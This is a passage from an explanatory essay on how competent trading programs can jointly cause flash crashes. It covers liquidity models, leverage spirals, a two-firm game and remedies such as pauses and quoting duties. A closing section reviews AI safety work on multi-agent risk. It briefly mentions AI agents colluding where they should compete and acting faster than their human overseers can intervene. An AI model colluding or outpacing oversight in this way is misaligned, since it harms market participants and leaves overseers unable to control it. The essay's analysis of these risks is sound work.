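The cases are also not a fair sample. Regulators describe a firm's mistakes in detail when they fine it, while a mistaken order that a hard limit blocks never becomes a case, so the table cannot show what share of potential crashes begin with mistakes.

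### Why competent traders can crash a market together

A market maker needs spare capital to buy during a rush of selling, but on most days that capital earns very little. Suppose a rush comes once every five years, and keeping enough capital for it costs a firm $1 million a year. If the firm would earn $3 million from each rush, the capital would bring in an average of $600,000 a year, so a sensible owner wouldn't keep it. But if it would also save other investors $10 million in each rush, or an average of $2 million a year, the market as a whole would be better off if the firm kept it.

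*Market Liquidity, Asset Prices and Welfare* (Huang and Wang, 2008) models this problem formally. People choose whether to pay in advance to be in the market at all times, as market makers do, or to pay only when they need to trade. A market maker's presence benefits everyone who might trade, but the market maker does not collect the full benefit. The market therefore supplies too little liquidity, even though everyone in the model chooses rationally.

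Huang and Wang's *Liquidity and Market Crashes* (2008) explains how a rush of selling might start without bad news. In this model, half of the traders who suffer a shock need to sell and the other half need to buy exactly as much. The shock also leaves them all with some risk they cannot trade away, so they all want to hold fewer shares than before. This makes the sellers more eager to trade and the buyers less eager.

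In a simplified example, each trader holds 100 shares and wants an exposure of 90 after a shock. A shock of 30 raises some traders' exposure to 130 and lowers the others' to 70, so the first group needs to sell 40 shares and the second needs to buy 20. If traders enter the market only when they are more than 30 shares from their target, only the sellers enter.

| Size of the shock, in shares | Sellers' gap | Buyers' gap | Who trades |
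|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 | Nobody |
| 30 | 40 | 20 | Sellers only |
| 100 | 110 | 90 | Both |

A medium-sized shock therefore brings in sellers without buyers, and the price has to drop until market makers are willing to buy. Kirilenko and colleagues use this theory to interpret the 2010 crash, and they point out that market makers in the E-mini had no formal duty to make markets.

The theory fits some cases better than others. It predicts that sudden falls are more common than sudden rises and that prices recover slowly. But in mini flash crashes prices jump about as often as they drop, in the 2014 Treasury event they jumped, and most of the crashes in the table reversed within minutes.

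Economists also disagree about whether market makers lack the incentive or the money to supply enough liquidity. Weill's *Leaning against the wind* (2005) shows that competing market makers supply the ideal amount if they have enough capital, and suggests that central banks should lend generously in a crisis. Huang and Wang warn that making it cheaper to enter the market during a crisis can leave everyone worse off, because fewer people will pay to become market makers in advance.

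### Losses, borrowing limits and shared responses

Traders who borrow can also be forced to sell. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* describes two spirals that reinforce each other. In a *loss spiral*, falling prices use up traders' capital, so they have to sell, which lowers prices further. In a *margin spiral*, lenders respond to the turbulence by demanding more collateral, which forces more sales.

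Suppose a firm has $10 million of its own and must put up 10% of the value of its position, so it holds $100 million of shares. A 2% price fall costs it $2 million. With $8 million left, it can hold only $80 million, so it has to sell $18 million of its remaining $98 million. If the lender also raises the requirement to 15%, the firm can hold only about $53 million and has to sell about $45 million instead.

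Lenders raise their collateral requirements because they often cannot tell whether a price fell on bad news or for lack of buyers. In October 1987 the requirement for some futures rose from $5,000 to $15,000 per contract. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that the same market can be stable in two conditions. In one, traders have plenty of funding and keep the market liquid, which keeps requirements low. In the other, the market is illiquid and requirements are high. A small loss can tip the market from the first condition into the second, which is one reason the feedback gain can jump.

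The margin spiral explains crises that last for days better than it explains a 13-minute crash, because lenders need time to change their terms. The loss spiral can be much faster. Cryptocurrency exchanges apply their limits automatically, but on the one exchange with good data, the measured feedback from liquidations alone was modest.

Borrowing isn't essential either. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) uses its title term for danger that arises inside a market because traders react to prices and their reactions move prices. It compares ordinary risk management to roulette, where a gambler's bets don't affect the wheel. A market in crisis is more like poker, since the outcome depends on what the other players do.

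One of Danielsson and Shin's examples comes from October 1998. Many funds had borrowed yen cheaply to buy American assets, and most forecasters expected the dollar to keep rising. When it weakened, the funds reversed their trades together, and the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 within two days. Danielsson and Shin think the roulette view is safe as long as traders hold varied opinions and positions, but fails when nearly everyone has made the same bet, however sensible it looked to each of them.

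### When leaving first pays

An invented example shows how two competent firms can cause a crash that both would prefer to avoid. Market makers A and B each own 1,000 shares worth $100 apiece, and neither may own more than 2,000. Investors are about to sell 2,000 shares in a hurry. The company's value has not changed, so the price will eventually return to $100.

If both firms stay, each buys 1,000 shares at $99 and later makes $1,000. If A leaves first, it sells its shares to B at $99, which brings B to its limit. The investors then have no market maker to trade with, and the price drops to $97. B's losses force it to sell all 2,000 shares at that price, for a loss of $5,000. A buys its shares back at $97 and gains $2,000. If both firms leave, they sell at an average of $96 and buy back at $98, so each loses $2,000.

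| | B stays | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | A gains $1,000, B gains $1,000 | A loses $5,000, B gains $2,000 |
| **A leaves** | A gains $2,000, B loses $5,000 | A loses $2,000, B loses $2,000 |

A and B each do better by leaving, whatever the other does, so both leave and lose $2,000 each. Both would have made money if both had stayed. A more skilful program would not change this, because leaving is already each firm's best choice.

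More capital would make staying the better choice for each firm, whatever the other did. Suppose each could own 4,000 shares and wait. If A left, B would buy all 3,000 shares on offer at $99 and make $3,000, while A would have to buy back at $100 and lose $1,000.

Pedersen (2009), in *When Everyone Runs for the Exit*, reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which a troubled firm has to sell. If it sells alone, the price falls from $116 to $108. If a healthy firm knows about the forced sale, it sells too and buys back afterwards, which pushes the price down to $100 and leaves the healthy firm $4 a share better off than if it had done nothing. The healthy firm's knowledge of its rival therefore makes the crash deeper. Pedersen finds that such runs happen only when the forced selling is large compared with other traders' spare capital. He also cites a model in which firms that repeatedly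 deal with one another usually cooperate, with occasional breakdowns.

### The case for capability as a cure

A crash is an opportunity for anyone who knows what an asset is worth. Someone who bought E-minis at the low of the 2010 flash crash made more than 6% in about 20 minutes. If more traders could recognise when an asset is underpriced and act in time, their buying would stop the fall earlier.

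Some evidence suggests that AI traders are getting better at avoiding bubbles. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) describes simulated markets of language models in which the older Llama 3.1 70B produced severe bubbles, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B priced the asset almost exactly at its true value. When the researchers mixed a bubble-prone model with a more rational one, the mispricing was often between the levels each model produced alone, but some mixed markets were priced as badly as those with only the bubble-prone model.

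Skilled traders could also anticipate one another. If everyone expects the price to rebound from $97 to $100, each has a reason to buy at $98 before the others do, and then at $99. In Pedersen's account, traders compete this way if they can trade often enough and have the capital to absorb the forced sales. Better-informed lenders would also help. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that a lender who knows a price fall is temporary can safely ask for less collateral, because a low price leaves less room for further losses. The margin spiral would then work in reverse and steady the market.

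More capable software would also remove many of the triggers for these crashes. A good execution algorithm would detect that buyers were disappearing and slow its selling, and a good order-entry system would reject an order thousands of times too large.

In the most ambitious version of the argument, interaction effects are themselves a form of incompetence. Danielsson and Shin compare the engineers of the Millennium Bridge, who did not foresee that pedestrians would adjust their steps to its wobble, with traders who ignore how the market will respond. By this standard, a program is badly designed if it treats prices as unaffected by its own actions and those of similar programs.

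### Why skilled traders may still leave

The argument is strong for a large trader, which pays for its own effect on prices. The mutual fund company in 2010 would have saved money with a more careful program. A small trader has much less incentive. Suppose the feedback gain is 0.8 and one firm accounts for 1% of it. If it stops selling when prices fall, the gain drops to 0.792, and an initial 1% fall grows to 4.8% instead of 5%. Everyone benefits slightly, but the firm alone bears the cost of keeping its shares.

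A firm can also recognise a bargain but be unable to buy it. In the two-firm example, both firms know that the price will return to $100, but their limits prevent them from waiting. A program that predicts a crash before others do can make more money by selling early than by buying as the price falls.

Speed helps a firm mainly when others are slower. If firms A and B both halve their reaction times, neither is more likely to leave the market first, but the crash comes sooner and people have less time to step in. Neither firm can safely slow down alone. The simulated AI agents in the previous section also made a crash deeper when they made decisions more often.

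Skill can make traders more alike, too. Pedersen points out that in the textbook model of investing, everyone who analyses the same data with the same aim ends up with the same portfolio. Real traders differ more than that, but the best of them still tend to own some of the same assets.

Pedersen's main example is August 2007, when many *quantitative funds*, which choose shares by mathematical rules, had to reduce their positions at the same time. By some estimates, they cut their holdings roughly in half. A typical portfolio lost about 25% in four days, more than thirty times its normal variation over such a period, then recovered much of the loss over the next two trading days. The funds owned some of the most heavily traded shares in the world, and outsiders barely noticed because the funds' selling pushed some prices down while their buying pushed others up.

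The similarity that Ross and colleagues found among more capable language models may have the same effect. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters provided only as much information as 1.4 independent ones would have.

### Serving the owner or serving the market

Much of the dispute depends on what "competent" means. Both firms' programs in the example are competent if that means serving their owners, and the crash happens anyway. We could instead call a program competent only if it keeps the market stable. Both programs would then be incompetent, and more competence would prevent the crash. But that claim would be true by definition, and we still wouldn't know whether the programs that firms will pay for would cause fewer crashes.

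Kohli describes the same conflict in AI wealth management, where rules that limit each client's losses are "sensible for each client and fragile in aggregate". An adviser who dropped such a rule to protect the market would fail the client.

A and B would each break a promise to stay if they could, but both would vote for a rule that forced them both to stay. A far-sighted owner might therefore support regulation while continuing to run a program that leaves first. More capable software could make it easier to design such rules and check that everyone follows them, but better trading programs would not automatically bring this improvement in how people govern the market.

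### Remedies and the diagnoses behind them

Testing, hard limits on orders and kill switches are designed to deal with mistakes inside a firm. They cost little compared with the losses they prevent, and firms benefit from them directly, but the American market access rule did not ensure that Knight had adequate ones. The same gap may exist for AI. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked either kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

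Ordinary testing reveals little about interaction effects. Danielsson and Shin criticise stress tests that apply a large shock to a bank's portfolio but assume that nobody else reacts. A firm would learn more by testing its program against copies of that program and of its rivals' programs, but it might conclude that its program should leave the market sooner.

Trading pauses are based on the assumption that buyers exist and need time to arrive. The five-second pause of 2010 fits this assumption, but price bands have a mixed record. The 2016 pause in sterling futures may have driven dealers away by removing the price they relied on. A pause is therefore most likely to help when it covers every market where traders would look for a price.

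People who try to vary traders' behaviour assume that the danger comes from everyone doing the same thing at once. The results depend on the kind of variety. Varied risk rules worked well in Kohli's simulation, but random differences in AI agents' opinions made severe falls up to 12% larger and cost clients as much as 2.3% a year. Regulators can also remove a shared reason to sell. British life insurers normally had to show that they would survive a further 25% fall in share prices. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the authorities suspended this test for several weeks so that insurers would not have to sell shares into a falling market.

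Duties to keep quoting are based on the assumption that the main problem is withdrawal. In a speech after the 2010 crash, quoted in *Market Making Obligations and Firm Value*, the chair of the SEC asked where the high-frequency firms that usually supplied most of the liquidity had been. Huang and Wang give such duties some theoretical support, since forcing everyone in their model to pay for a constant presence can make all of them better off. The effect depends on how the duty is designed. In the two-firm example, a duty on both firms turns a $2,000 loss for each into a $1,000 gain, but a duty on B alone costs it $5,000 whenever A leaves, so B would probably stop making markets. A duty that firms can satisfy with one-cent offers, as they could on US stock exchanges in 2010, achieves nothing.

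These remedies can also work better together. When Kohli used only a strict limit on the agents' share of daily trading, the limit took effect on 54% of days. When a looser limit was combined with varied risk rules and slower selling, it took effect on only 0.7% of days, and the combination reduced severe falls slightly more than the strict limit alone.

### Perrow and accidents in well-run systems

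Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He blamed such accidents on *interactive complexity* (parts affect one another unexpectedly) combined with *tight coupling* (problems spread before anyone can stop them). Good management makes these accidents rarer but cannot eliminate them, and extra safety devices may not help, because each adds new ways for parts to interact.

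Electronic markets have both features, and some of their safety devices have caused trouble. In 2010, many firms' automatic pauses took buyers out of the market at the same time. In 2015, trading pauses in some shares made it harder to value the funds that held them.

Perrow's theory fits Knight's accident better than it fits crashes caused purely by interaction effects. Perrow was mainly concerned with small failures that combine, as Knight's did. In a pure interaction effect, every program works as intended, and the crash results from how the programs respond to one another. Such a crash can also be foreseeable. Anyone who knew how much money followed portfolio insurance in 1987 could have worked out that falling prices would lead to heavy selling.

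It is also easier to loosen the coupling in a market than in a nuclear reactor. An exchange can stop trading for five seconds or five minutes with modest disruption, while a reactor keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down. Critics of Perrow point to aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. His theory doesn't predict how often accidents should happen, so neither a long quiet period nor another crash would show whether it is right. It is more useful as a warning to check how a new safeguard will affect the ones already in place.

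### Flash crashes in AI safety

AI risk researchers often cite the 2010 crash as a warning about what may happen when many AI agents interact. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the fullest treatment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They divide failures among groups of agents into *miscoordination* (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), *conflict* (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and *collusion* (agents cooperate where they should compete). They also list seven factors that make such failures more likely, including *destabilising dynamics*, for which the 2010 crash is their leading example.

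Hammond and colleagues think flash crashes differ from other feedback loops, such as arms races, in their speed. Competition favours agents that act much faster than the people overseeing them, so people have little chance to intervene. They add that the danger could grow if a few AI models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly independent agents. Their proposed remedies include compulsory pauses, a return to earlier strategies when behaviour becomes extreme, limits on how many agents may interact, and control over whether different agents update their models at the same time.

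Accounts of the crash in this literature vary in accuracy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls it a "critical cautionary tale" and says that trading algorithms triggered it. This goes too far, because the likely trigger was an instruction people gave to one program. Hammond and colleagues are more careful, noting that later studies found high-frequency trading contributed to the crash but did not cause it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the most cautious account, describing algorithmic trading only as a contributor and pointing out that the programs were not language models.

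The crashes support an important claim in this work, that making each agent serve its owner well is not enough to make a group of agents safe. The 2010 crash is an imperfect example because a careless instruction probably started it. The 2014 Treasury event is a better one, since investigators found no large mistake behind it. The forced sales of October 2025 and the portfolio insurance of 1987 are also good examples.

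The crashes are weaker evidence about how AI agents will behave in future. Hammond and colleagues focus mainly on agents that adapt to one another, whereas most of the programs in these crashes seem to have followed fixed rules. Adaptive agents might learn to steady a market or to exploit its weaknesses, and simulations have produced both behaviors.

It is also uncertain how well the lesson applies to other settings. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a scenario in which millions of shopping agents all switch to the cheapest seller, which then raises its price and drives them to the next one. In a flash crash, falling prices cause more selling, which lowers prices further, but in the shopping example, rising prices drive buyers away, which should bring prices back down. Prices would probably swing up and down rather than collapse, and the swings would be smaller if the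 agents switched at different times.

Financial markets also have protections that other systems may lack. Exchanges can halt trading and cancel some trades, and investors who know roughly what a company is worth can buy when its price falls far below that. Most of the flash crashes reversed within minutes for this reason. Hammond and colleagues mention power grids and battlefields as other places where fast agents might destabilise one another. No one can cancel a blackout or a military strike afterwards as an exchange can cancel a trade, so a feedback loop no stronger than the one in 2010 could do much more lasting harm there. The financial cases show that such loops can form among programs that work as intended, but they provide little evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.
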